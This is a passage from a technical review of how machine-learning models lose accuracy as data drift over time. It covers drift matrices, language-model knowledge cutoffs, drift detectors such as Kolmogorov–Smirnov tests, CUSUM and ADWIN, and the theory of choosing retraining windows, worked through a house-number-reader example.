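| ViT-B, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 6.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B, pretrained on images with captions | 5.5% |

Accuracy generally fell as the time between the training period and the test images grew, whether the images came from before or after that period. The test used 80 images of each kind per period, or 8,560 in all, so losses of this size can't be due to chance.

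Pégeot and colleagues also trained the same network on different numbers of images. With 200 images of each kind, DINOv2 lost 3.8% on average outside the training period. With 20, it lost 2.0%, although it was less accurate in every period. The architecture and pretraining were identical, so neither can account for the smaller loss. As with the small perceptron, the model that had learned less about its training period lost less on data from other periods.

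Losses were larger for human-made objects than for animals and plants. Lions looked the same in 2020 as in 2007, but laptops, cars and skyscrapers had changed. The photographers and cameras may have changed too, so changes in the objects may not account for all of the loss. A single figure for all 107 kinds would still mislead someone who needed to recognise only clothing or only birds.

### Wild-Time and the choice of data sets

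Holzinger and Colletti modelled their matrices on *Wild-Time*, which offered two ways to test for ageing. One trains a model at every date and tests it on the next few dates, which fills part of a drift matrix. The other, and the main one, uses a single split between past and future. For ordinary training, the single split gave these results:

| Task | Score in period | Average score on later data |
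|---|---|---|
| Sex label of a yearbook portrait | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Category of a paper from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

*Wild-Time* reports an average drop of 20% in its abstract, but the drops in its table average about 15% of the starting score. The result for hospital deaths is especially uncertain because its standard deviation over three training runs was 9 points. *Wild-Time* also tested a dozen other training methods, some designed for changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

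These figures can't show how common gradual drift is, because *Wild-Time* selected data sets in which performance dropped substantially and gradually. It left out data with sudden changes on the grounds that other benchmarks already covered them. The table would look the same if the search had turned up a hundred dated data sets and only six had shown a loss. The results show that gradual drift can substantially reduce performance, but an engineer can't use them to estimate the chance of a loss in a new application.

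Even these data sets don't all show a steady decline. Models trained on pre-1970 portraits did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. This matches the gains after the 1978 cutoff in Holzinger and Colletti's matrices and suggests that portraits from around that time were unusually hard to classify.

### Separating harder data from failure to adapt

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, proposed three measures to separate later data that is harder for any model from a model's failure to keep up. Each compares scores within a drift matrix. The basic quantity is the ratio

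g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

where A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. The denominator is the accuracy of a model trained at time τ itself, so the ratio compares scores in the same column. Iovine and colleagues call the denominator an "oracle" and set any ratio above 1 to 1.

The temporal adaptation score is the model's average accuracy over the next few periods, divided by the oracle's average over the same periods. The stability horizon is how far ahead the ratio stays above a chosen threshold. The drift horizon is the time until accumulated changes in accuracy exceed a chosen limit.

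On Yearbook around 1970, one method scored about 99% on portraits from the same period and 77% on later ones, with an adaptation score near 90%. If the 77% and the adaptation score cover the same years, models trained on those years would have averaged about 86%. In that case, roughly 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder portraits and 9 from failure to adapt. Iovine and colleagues also plotted the portraits by decade and found that the male and female groups, well separated in 1955–1964, increasingly overlapped afterwards.

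The adaptation score of 90% overstates how well the model adapted. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50% here, so a model that had learned nothing would have an adaptation score of about 58%. Measured from 50%, an accuracy of 77% is only about three quarters of the way to the oracle's 86%. A single year of Yearbook also has only about 400 portraits to train on, so the oracle is not a true upper limit, and its lower accuracy raises the old model's adaptation score.

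The horizons depend even more on the chosen settings. For satellite images, Iovine and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6, so a model counted as stable even after losing up to 40% of the accuracy that a retrained one would have. By that standard, a model updated yearly stayed stable for an average of 5.1 years after its last update, and its average drift horizon was 6.4 years. But they could look only six years ahead, and they recorded a 7 whenever accuracy didn't cross the limit in that time, which happened for eight of the ten starting years. They interpret horizons of about six years for most methods as a common limit on adaptation, but the length of the test could also explain them.

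### The shapes of ageing curves

Averages of this kind also don't show how a loss develops. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, plotted error against a model's age, the time since its training. They tested 128 pairs, matching four kinds of model with 32 data sets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each pair, they simulated 20,000 releases on random dates. Each time, they trained the model on one year of data, tested it at a random later age, and divided its squared error by its error at release.

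Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the pairs, but give no minimum rise in error that counted as degradation. The curves themselves are more informative than the percentage:

| Shape | What happens to the error |
|---|---|
| Gradual | It rises no faster than a straight line and sometimes falls back |
| Explosive | It stays low for a long time, then climbs steeply |
| Increasingly variable | The typical error stays moderate, but the gap between good and bad cases widens |
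| Seasonal | It rises and falls over a year |

In one explosive case, a neural network was accurate for about a year and then began to fail, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. A sudden jump in the quantity to be predicted did not cause the failure, because Vela and colleagues had excluded data sets with such jumps. An operator who checked the network's error rate every month during that year would have seen no sign of the coming failure.

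Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data, and that its true causes should be corrected in the models. The first claim is too strong, because the true error rate of an unchanged model can rise only if the distribution changes. Their screening also covered only the quantity to be predicted, so it could have missed a change in the inputs. But drift alone doesn't determine how large the loss is or when it occurs. Two models can respond differently to the same drift, and steady drift can cause a sudden failure, as it did with the fading house numbers.

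A model's age is a poor guide to its error when the error varies with the seasons. When Vela and colleagues trained a network on three months of weather data instead of twelve, its error followed a stronger yearly cycle with higher peaks. Twelve months after training, such a model is back in the season it was trained on. Someone who tests it once a year could see low error every time and miss the months when it fails. The errors of the flight and hospital models also followed yearly cycles, although these models predicted delays of well under an hour and their original data showed no visible seasonal pattern.

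### Language models and events after the cutoff

A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. It can later become outdated because it lacks new facts, such as who won a recent election, or because people write differently. *Wild-Time* illustrates a change in language with the phrase "neural network attack", which was at first popular in papers on computer security and later became more common in machine learning. Such a change could cause a model that sorts papers by title to make more mistakes, even if it is never asked about recent events.

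*TiEBe* (2025) measured missing facts by asking models about notable world events. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for those from 2023 to 2025, which matches the models' cutoffs, between 2023 and August 2024. Most models also refused more often to answer questions about the later events. Refusals lower the accuracy score, but they do less harm than confident wrong answers. The 2023 to 2025 group includes some events from before the cutoffs, so accuracy on events after the cutoffs is probably lower than the group's average.

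The drop at the cutoff is sharp because the training text stops there, even if the world changes no faster than before. In use, the loss can still build up slowly, because few questions at first concern events after the cutoff, and their share grows over time.

A model's knowledge of some facts can also end before its stated cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested two sizes of OLMo 2, an openly released model with a cutoff around 2023, on 18 recurring facts. Some answers were correct for 2023, while others had been correct in earlier years. The study also lists an effective cutoff for each of 13 models, which is the month whose text the model predicts best. This date describes the text as a whole, and individual facts can be older.

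A model can keep repeating old facts because its training text contains more about them than about their replacements. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, describes an earlier test of eight models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed, which is a case of concept shift. Performance fell sharply on questions that needed the current answer, and the models often gave the outdated one. A later training cutoff may not solve the problem if most of the text about a treatment dates from before the change.

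### Language models and changes in text

For running text, models are usually measured by perplexity, which reflects how well they predict each next word. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compared a model trained once on news up to January 2012 with one that received monthly updates. On later news, the perplexity of the model without updates was 30% higher. News contains new names and events as well as new usage, so the 30% reflects both missing facts and changes in language.

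Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, built drift matrices from three large collections of web text, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. For each year in each collection, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on that year's text alone, then tested it on every year. To remove differences in difficulty, they compared each model with the one trained on the test year:

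excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the prediction loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. It was also larger for models tested on later text than for models tested on earlier text.

This difference probably arises because old kinds of text persist while new kinds appear. A distance such as total variation can't explain it, because the distance is the same in both directions. In the matrix for house numbers, the year 10 reader does as well on year 0 plates as the year 0 reader, because it was trained on both styles. The year 0 reader was trained on only one, and it is 7.2 points behind on year 10 plates. A test on older data would therefore underestimate the loss from ageing. The tests on shopfronts from 2017 and 2018 had this weakness.

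Thomas and colleagues found changes in the text beyond facts the model lacked. Documents became longer and easier to compress, and their mix of parts of speech moved steadily away from that of 2013. But these measurements don't show how much of the excess loss comes from changes in style and how much from new names and events. A test could separate the two by supplying the new facts with each question, so that a model would only need to understand the wording. Any remaining loss would be better evidence of changed language.

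The data reflect both gradual drift in what people wrote and an abrupt change in how web pages were collected. The sharpest yearly change in topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, expanded its coverage. The number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the estimated share of machine-written text rose sharply in the two collections that extend that far. Most of the other trends began years earlier, so machine-written text can't be their only cause.

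### How the test affects the measured loss

A drop after the cutoff can also reflect an advantage the model had on earlier data. *Test of Time* (2025) built two tests from the same arXiv papers. One used questions written by a language model that take several steps to answer, and the other required models to fill in words removed from the original text. Accuracy on the missing words mostly fell for papers published after the cutoff, but accuracy on the written questions did not.

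*Test of Time* attributes this to recognition. A model may have seen the exact sentences of older papers in training, which helps it restore a missing word but helps less when another model has written a new question from the material. The fall on the missing-word test would then partly reflect the lack of memorised text for newer papers, much as the hospital network's 96.6% benefited from slides it had already seen. A company that uses a model to answer new questions could overestimate the effect of ageing if it relied on the missing-word test. The result on generated questions doesn't show that models never age, though, because it covers only questions based on scientific papers.

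Results for more recent models also vary between tests. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from 2026, on questions about news from 2007 to 2020. They also tested them on matching scientific papers from 2012 to 2025 to the work they cite. Accuracy was higher for later years on the news questions but lower for later years on the citation test. The news questions all predate the model by years, so their trend can't reflect a loss after the training cutoff. The citation scores come from a single row of a drift matrix. Without a model trained on later papers for comparison, they don't show whether the newer citations were harder for all models.

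In the same study, Thomas and colleagues tested how quickly benchmark scores go out of date by using scores from earlier years to predict the next year's score, with 19 open models and 12 dated collections. Predictions from the most recent year alone had an average error about a third smaller than predictions from the mean of all past years. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the evaluation was twelve months old rather than one month old.

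Prediction errors grew smoothly with the age of the evaluation. Gradual drift would produce this pattern, but abrupt shifts could too, because the curves average many models and collections. If each changed abruptly at a different date, an older evaluation would be more likely to have one of those changes between it and the present, so the average error could still rise smoothly.

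## Detecting abrupt and gradual change

A drift matrix shows how a model has aged only after someone has collected and labelled data from every period. Operators who want to know sooner run a drift detector, a procedure that raises an alarm when recent data or errors differ from a reference. It can work from the model's errors on cases with known answers, from the inputs, or from the model's outputs, and each of these signals misses something:

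| Signal | What the operators need | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on labelled cases | Correct answers for recent photographs | Changes that have not yet caused mistakes, and mistakes whose labels have not arrived |
| Inputs | Recent photographs | Concept shift |
| Outputs | The model's recent answers or confidence | Concept shift, and new inputs that produce the same outputs as old ones |

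Only errors on labelled cases show directly that accuracy has fallen, but the labels often come late. The main example in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will fail to renew, where the correct answer arrives 37 days after the prediction. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. If house-number labels took 37 days, a model that reads 100,000 photographs a year would process about 10,000 after an abrupt change before its operators saw the first relevant label. At an error rate of 18.8%, as in the town with 60% new-style plates, it would misread about 1,900 of them.

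Labels that arrive quickly don't help detect a change that hasn't caused any mistakes yet. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bolt that slowly loosens but holds until it falls out. The fading house numbers likewise caused few mistakes in their first four years.

Monitoring inputs can give an earlier warning and needs no labels, but it can't reveal concept shift, such as the change on the renumbered street. Monitoring the model's outputs has the same weakness, but it requires no extra data collection and is well suited to detecting label shift. When an estate of long streets makes three-digit numbers more common, three-digit answers normally become more common too. Outputs are less useful if the reader mistakes new-style plates for other ordinary numbers with its usual confidence, because the recorded answers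 then look much as they did before.

### Two-sample tests

The standard way to compare inputs or outputs is a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Take the town with fading paint, where stroke widths have a mean of 10 mm at launch, a standard deviation of 1 mm, and a mean that falls by 0.5 mm a year. The operators keep 1,000 photographs from launch as the reference, collect 1,000 recent ones, and measure the stroke width in each. For every width w, they work out the share of plates in each sample with strokes no wider than w. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

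D = max over w of |F_launch(w) − F_recent(w)|

They then compare D with the gaps that chance alone produces. For two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution, D exceeds 0.061 about 5% of the time, so a larger D counts as an alarm. After one month of weathering the true gap is only 0.017, which the test will usually miss. The true gap passes 0.061 within four months and reaches 0.197 after a year, when the reader still misreads only about 0.02% of plates. The operators therefore have several years to prepare for the failure.

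A photograph has many features besides stroke width, and each additional test makes a false alarm more likely. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With ten features and an overall risk of 5%, the operators raise an alarm only if some feature shows a gap so large that chance would produce it less than 0.5% of the time.

Other tests compare all the features at once. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) checks whether pairs of examples from the same sample are, on average, more similar than pairs from different samples. A domain classifier learns from half the data to tell old photographs from recent ones. If it does better than chance on the other half, the two distributions differ.

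Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on handwritten digits and on small pictures of animals and vehicles. They simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating images or removing much of one class. The best method overall was also one of the simplest. It ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the probabilities that an ordinary classifier gave to the ten possible answers, with the Bonferroni correction. The table shows how often it detected shifts of different sizes:

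| Size of shift | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The domain classifier needed more data than the tests on the classifier's outputs. With 100 images, it detected 21% of all the shifts, while those tests detected 47%. Detection also depended on the share of altered images. When the shift affected only a tenth of the images, the best method detected it 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% with 10,000. The early years of plate replacement are similar, with a few unfamiliar plates among many familiar ones.

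A test can also detect differences that don't matter. One detected a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this did not harm the classifier. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest asking people to label the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, and checking the model on those. For the house-number reader, most of these would be new-style plates, and its accuracy on them would be about 70%. This would show that the new plates are a problem, but the operators would still need to know what share of the town's plates are new-style to work out accuracy for the whole town.

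### A cumulative sum of errors

When labels are available, the operators can check the errors one by one as they arrive. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence that the error rate has risen. Ewan Page described the method in 1954, decades before anyone used it on machine learning models. For the house-number reader, let x be 1 if the reader gets a labelled photograph wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

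S₀ = 0  
Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − b − k)

Here b is the baseline error rate, and k is the allowance, the rise in error the operators are willing to ignore. They raise an alarm when S reaches a chosen level h. Suppose b is 2%, k is 5 percentage points and h is 20. Each correct answer lowers S by 0.07, but never below zero, and each mistake raises it by 0.93. While the error rate is 2%, these changes average −0.05 per photograph, so S stays close to zero.

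Now suppose contractors fit new-style plates to 60% of the houses in a few days, and the error rate jumps to 18.8%. S now rises by an average of 0.188 − 0.07 = 0.118 per labelled photograph and reaches 20 after about 170 of them. This takes less than a day if someone labels every photograph. If annotators check only one in a hundred, it takes about two months, and the reader makes about 3,200 mistakes in that time.

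The same detector is very slow in the town where the share of new-style plates rises by three points a year. The error rate climbs by 0.84 points a year, so it doesn't exceed 7%, the sum of the baseline and the allowance, until almost six years after launch. S doesn't begin to climb on average until then, more than two years after accuracy has fallen below 95%. A run of chance errors may set off the alarm a little earlier.

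With the allowance k lowered to one point, S starts to climb on average after about 14 months, and the detector also catches the sudden jump sooner, after about 127 labelled photographs. However, the detector then also responds to small and temporary changes. If snow raised the error rate to 4% every winter, this detector would raise an alarm after about 2,000 labelled photographs, while the one with the five-point allowance would raise none. The operators therefore have to decide in advance how small a rise matters to them, because a setting chosen to catch sudden failures can miss years of drift.

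### ADWIN and windows that change length

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a method meant to spare users from guessing how fast the data will change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results, where each result is again 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and adjusts the window's length to the data.

Whenever a result arrives, ADWIN adds it to the window and then tries different ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it drops the oldest results and checks again. One version of the threshold is

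ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The older part contains n₀ results, the newer part n₁, and the whole window n. The user chooses δ, which controls how often ADWIN cuts a window in which nothing has changed. The threshold is lower when both parts are large, so ADWIN responds to small differences only when it has plenty of data. The window grows during a stable period and shrinks after a change.

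Suppose the window holds 10,000 results with an error rate of 2% when the contractors replace the plates, and the error rate on new photographs rises to 18.8%. With δ at 0.002, the difference exceeds the threshold after about 310 new labelled photographs. A more complex threshold that accounts for how much the results vary would need fewer.

Under gradual drift, with 1,000 labelled photographs a month and the simpler threshold, ADWIN detects the drift only after about five and a half years, when it first cuts its window. From then on it drops the oldest results as new ones arrive, so the window stays roughly that long. The error rates in its older and newer halves differ by about 2.4 points, whether accuracy has fallen by five points since launch or by fifteen. An operator who judged the damage by that difference would badly underestimate it, because the window no longer includes the results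 from launch.

### Why the reference should stay at launch

The same problem is worse with short windows. Suppose the operators have no labels, so each month they sample 1,000 photographs and count the new-style plates, whose share rises by 0.25 points a month. If they compare each month with the one before, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points in the fifth year and 2 points in the tenth, so the monthly rise is too small to detect reliably. For the rise to equal two standard errors in the fifth year, they would need more than 160,000 photographs a month, which is more than the reader receives in a year.

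If they compare the same 1,000 photographs with those from launch, the difference after five years is 15 points, with a standard error of 1.1 points, which is large enough to detect easily. The monthly comparisons miss it because each one starts from a new baseline, so it measures only one of the sixty small changes and not their total.

The reference for an unchanged model should be data from the time of its training and testing, because its parameters and the accuracy its makers promised both date from then. When the operators retrain the model, they should choose a new reference to match. Until then, they should keep the same reference, however much the data change.

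A moving reference is still useful for finding abrupt changes. If contractors replace 60% of the plates, a comparison with the previous month shows a difference of 60 points. It also shows when the change happened, which a comparison with launch may not show if the town had already been drifting for years. Operators can run both comparisons with little extra effort.

A fixed reference also has drawbacks. If all the launch photographs date from July, snow on the plates in January will look like a shift, so the reference needs to cover a full year. After a harmless change, such as the newly painted front doors, a test on whole photographs will raise an alarm every month for as long as the doors keep their colour. The operators may then reasonably adopt a new reference, but they should first check the reader's accuracy on labelled photographs, a step that automatic updating skips.

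### A benchmark of 14 detectors

On real data, it is hard to say which detector works best, because usually no one knows when the distribution changed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, which Vitor Cerqueira and four colleagues presented at the KDD conference in 2026, gets round this by inserting artificial changes into real data. They used seven data sets, on subjects such as electricity prices, weather and road surfaces, and first shuffled each one to remove any changes already there. Then they picked a random moment in the stream and introduced one of four kinds of drift:

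- they dropped many of the examples from one class;
- they gave one class the label of another;
- they put the input features in a different order;
- they removed every example in which a chosen feature was above its median.

Each change was either abrupt or gradual. In a gradual change, the chance that an example was altered rose steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 to 2,500 examples. Cerqueira and colleagues ran 50 trials for each data set and kind of drift, with 14 detectors. They chose the settings for each data set using only the other six. An alarm counted as correct if it came between the start of the change and a deadline 500 to 2,500 examples after the change ended.

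Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is roughly the share of changes that a detector caught. These are the averages over the four kinds of drift for five of the detectors:

| Detector | Recall, abrupt | Recall, gradual | Precision, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPD (compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy) | 56% | 46% | 21% |
| SEED (compares parts of a window, as ADWIN does) | 54% | 48% | 20% |
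| ADWIN | 48% | 24% | 6% |
| DDM (sets a limit on the rise in the error rate) | 19% | 81% | 6% |
| CUSUM | 17% | 11% | 8% |

Even the two best detectors missed about half of the gradual changes, and four out of five of their alarms were false. DDM seems to do far better on gradual drift than on abrupt drift, but it raised so many false alarms that some of its correct ones were probably lucky. Another detector, GMA, caught almost every change of either kind, but more than nine in ten of its alarms were false.

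The benchmark also confirms that a detector looking only at inputs misses changes that affect only the labels. One such detector, ABCD(X), had a nearly perfect score when the features abruptly changed order, but scored zero when one class took the label of another.

Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that gradual drift is systematically harder to detect than abrupt drift, but "systematically" is too strong for their results as a whole. They base the conclusion mainly on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Most detectors had a lower median F1 for gradual changes, even though the period in which an alarm counted as correct included the whole transition and was twice as long as for abrupt changes. In their appendix, however, F1 was higher for gradual drift in 32 of 36 comparisons on three streams of artificial data. The longer period may be part of the reason.

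The results are also hard to apply to something like the house-number reader. The longest gradual change lasted 2,500 examples, which is nine days of photographs for a reader that receives 100,000 a year, so the benchmark has nothing comparable to a ten-year drift. The classifier also kept learning after every example, so unlike an unchanged model, it could adapt during a slow change and make fewer of the errors that a detector needs. Labels arrived immediately, which Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic, and shuffling removed seasons and every other natural pattern in time. The benchmark also has no incremental drift, such as the fading paint.

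### Recency prediction and a limit on false alarms

The risk of a false alarm grows the longer a detector runs. If a test is run at the 5% level every month and nothing changes, there is a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in five years. In 2022, Luo and colleagues proposed a test for gradual change that limits this risk over the detector's whole life. They designed it for robots that repeat the same task, such as a plane taxiing along a runway.

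One way to detect change is to set aside some of the original images and train a small network to pick the more recent of two images. Each new image is paired with a random one of these originals, and the network predicts which is newer. If the distribution hasn't changed, nothing in the images reveals their order, so the network is right half the time no matter how good it is. After each prediction, the new image is added to the training data so that the network can learn what the latest changes look like. New images are always compared with the set-aside originals, so the reference stays fixed.

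With Sₙ for the number of correct guesses out of n, the test calculates

Mₙ = e^(t·Sₙ) / ((1 + e^t)/2)ⁿ

M starts at 1. In the experiments t was 1, so a correct guess multiplied M by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. If the two are equally likely, the average factor is 1, so M has no tendency to grow. By Doob's inequality, a quantity of this kind has at most a 1 in C chance of ever reaching C. Luo and colleagues raised the alarm at 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 correct guesses.

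One experiment tried the test in a flight simulator, with morning and afternoon images as the original data and evening images as the new data. Over 100 trials, the alarm came after an average of 14 evening images, one from each taxiing run. An older method with the same guarantee took 161 and missed the change in 34 of the trials. In 300 trials without any change, the new test gave two false alarms. In another experiment, a small robot practised docking while one more white strip covered its visual target after each attempt. The alarm came at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30.

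The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed changes, and slow drift in the house-number town would be hard to detect. If new-style plates are the only difference from launch, even the best possible guesser is right whenever the recent photograph shows a new-style plate and half the time otherwise. Its success rate is therefore 0.5 + s/2, where s is the share of recent photographs showing new-style plates. With t at 1, M grows in the long run only if more than 62% of guesses are right. That requires an s of about 0.24, which the town reaches after eight years. With t at 0.2, 52.5% is enough, and the town reaches that level in 20 months. However, the smaller t makes M grow more slowly after an abrupt change, so choosing t involves the same compromise as choosing the allowance in CUSUM.

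Luo and colleagues also say that the test needs separate episodes, because many images from one run may all be unusual for the same reason, and that it is useful mainly when some time passes between the change and the failure. In their view, a single strange image can't show whether the distribution has moved or something rare has happened.

### Window size and delay

Some methods try to judge each image separately, because they can then give an answer at once. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared them with tests on windows of images. When classifiers trained on one collection of aerial photographs were applied to others, one network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Methods that judged single images took at most a few thousandths of a second but separated the collections poorly, with an AUC between 0.71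 and 0.77. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the window grew, although some needed only 16 images.

The delay before an alarm is the time to fill the window plus the time to compute the test. Almansour and Tonguz measured only the computing time, because the time to fill the window depends on how fast images arrive. For the house-number reader, filling the window takes far longer than computing the test. At 100,000 photographs a year, a window of 64 takes nearly six hours to fill, and a window of 1,000 takes almost four days.

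After an abrupt change, the plate reader makes mistakes at the full new rate throughout that wait, which is a reason to keep one window short. Under gradual drift, waiting adds few mistakes because the share of new-style plates rises by only about 0.06 points in a week. The operators can collect thousands of photographs before the share moves noticeably, and they need that many to detect a small difference from launch, so they also need a longer window.

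### Real change and broken data

An alarm by itself doesn't show whether a change was abrupt or gradual. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a software library for studying shifts in health data, compares every month with every other, so users don't have to choose a single reference period. It then plots the months as points on a map, with similar months close together. An abrupt change appears as a jump from one month to the next, a gradual change as a continuous path, and seasonal variation as a repeating loop. The method works on past records rather than as a live alarm, but it can show which kind of change an alarm has found.

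A map of notes from 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain, from 2014 to 2025, showed a slow drift over the years, a difference between warm and cold months, and an abrupt change at the end of 2014. New protocols and a new system for storing records caused the abrupt change. Models trained only on the 2014 notes did worst on later calls. A smaller change in March 2020 remains unexplained, although its date suggests the pandemic as a cause.

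The 2014 case and the Boston hospital's switch to a new record system in 2008 show that a large shift in the data needn't mean that the world has changed. Leest and colleagues describe how hard it can be to tell from the data alone whether it has. If the streaming service's records show customers listening less, they may really be losing interest, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match some customers with their listening history and filled in zeros, in which case just as many will renew as before.

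A wrong guess about the cause leads to wrong estimates of the model's performance. One common method of estimating performance without new labels gives more weight to past customers who resemble the current ones. When Leest and colleagues simulated a real fall in listening, this method estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01. When they simulated the matching failure, it was off by 0.16. A method that assumes only the records have changed was off by 0.05 for the matching failure and 0.41 for the real fall in listening.

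Their solution is to record what happens inside the data pipeline, such as whether each match succeeded and how old the data are. They can then reproduce a known fault on past customers whose outcomes they know, adjust for changes in the mix of customers, and run the model on the result. This generally gave better estimates than assuming a single cause, and it helped show which repair was worth making. In one simulated week, the software failed to find many customers' profiles, but fixing this would have helped little. The most useful repair would have been to correct an error in the payment data.

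The method has not yet been tested on a real fault. Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and, in most tests, assumed that someone had already identified them correctly. In another simulated week, when the share of customers leaving had nearly doubled, the method missed a sharp fall in performance.

The operators of the house-number reader could easily keep similar records. Suppose a software update on some of the camera cars starts to crop the last digit from some photographs. A two-sample test would raise an alarm, just as it would if contractors had put up new number plates. But the cropped photographs would come only from cars with the new software, on any street they visited, whereas new plates would appear in photographs from every car that visited the streets where the contractors had worked. If the operators had stored the software version with each photograph, they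 could identify the cause in minutes and fix the software instead of needlessly retraining the reader.

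## Retraining on labelled data and how much of the past to keep

When the house-number reader's accuracy has fallen, the operators usually label newer photographs and retrain the model. They then have to choose a training window, the stretch of recent data to retrain on. A short window gives the model too few examples to learn from, but lengthening it brings in many photographs of the town as it used to be.

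### The best window under steady drift

Suppose that the distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most D from each labelled example to the next, and that the operators train on the latest n examples. Let d be the model's VC dimension, the measure of complexity in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out constant factors, the retrained model's error rate exceeds that of the best model of its kind by roughly

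√(d/n) + nD

The term √(d/n) is the sampling error, which shrinks as the window grows. The term nD is the drift error. The oldest example in the window came from a distribution up to nD away from today's, so a model's error rate over the window can differ from its error rate today by up to that amount. The sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to n is zero:

½ · √d · n^(−3/2) = D, so n = (d / 4D²)^(1/3)

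With this n, the sum equals about 1.89 × (dD)^(1/3). The error therefore grows as the cube root of the drift rate, and halving it would take drift eight times slower. For d = 10 and D = one in a million, the best window is about 13,600 examples and the error term is about 0.04:

| Window | Sampling error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,360 | 0.086 | 0.001 | 0.087 |
| 6,800 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
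| 13,600 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 27,200 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.046 |
| 136,000 | 0.009 | 0.136 | 0.145 |

A window half or twice the best length adds only about half a percentage point to the sum. Larger mistakes add more, and a window ten times too long is worse than one ten times too short. The estimate is also cautious, because under steady drift the average example in the window is only half as far from the present as the oldest. Replacing nD with nD/2 lengthens the window to about 21,500 examples and lowers the sum to 0.032.

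D measures drift per labelled example, so it depends on how fast the operators label as well as on how fast the town changes. In the town where the share of new-style plates rises by three percentage points a year, with d still at 10, the best window is about 30,000 photographs if the operators label all 100,000 a year. That is under four months of photographs, and the sum is 0.027. If they label one in a hundred, the best window is about 1,400 photographs, which take 17 months to collect, and the sum is 0.13. Both sums are too low for a program that reads photographs, because its d would be far above 10. Even the linear model with a d of 1,601 would have a sum of 0.22 when D is one in a million.

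### What the theory of drifting targets proves

The cube-root rate dates from the 1990s, although the earliest work found a different rate. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) study pure concept shift with no ambiguous cases. The inputs always come from the same distribution. At every moment some rule in a known class gives the right answer for every input, but the rule changes slightly from one example to the next.

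Their method ignores all but the most recent examples and predicts with the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. It keeps the error rate below ε as long as D, the chance that two successive true rules disagree on an input, is at most a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). They also prove that, for two common classes of rule, no method can tolerate drift faster than a constant times ε²/d, however much computing power it has. Apart from the logarithm, the error therefore grows as the square root of dD.

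The window calculation gives the same rate after a small change: when a perfect rule exists, the sampling error is about d/n instead of √(d/n), because a few clear mistakes are enough to rule out a bad candidate. When even the best rule makes mistakes, the learner has to compare error rates, which takes many more examples. The sum d/n + nD is lowest at n = √(d/D), where it equals 2√(dD). With d = 10 and D = one in a million, the window shrinks to about 3,200 examples and the error to 0.006.

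*On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) covers the general case, in which inputs and answers can both change and no model need be perfect. A learner can stay within ε of the best model if D, the drift per example, is at most a constant times ε³/(d log(1/ε)). For this to be possible, D must be at most a constant times ε³/d. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the smallest achievable ε is therefore the cube root of dD. Later work by Long closed the gap between the two conditions.

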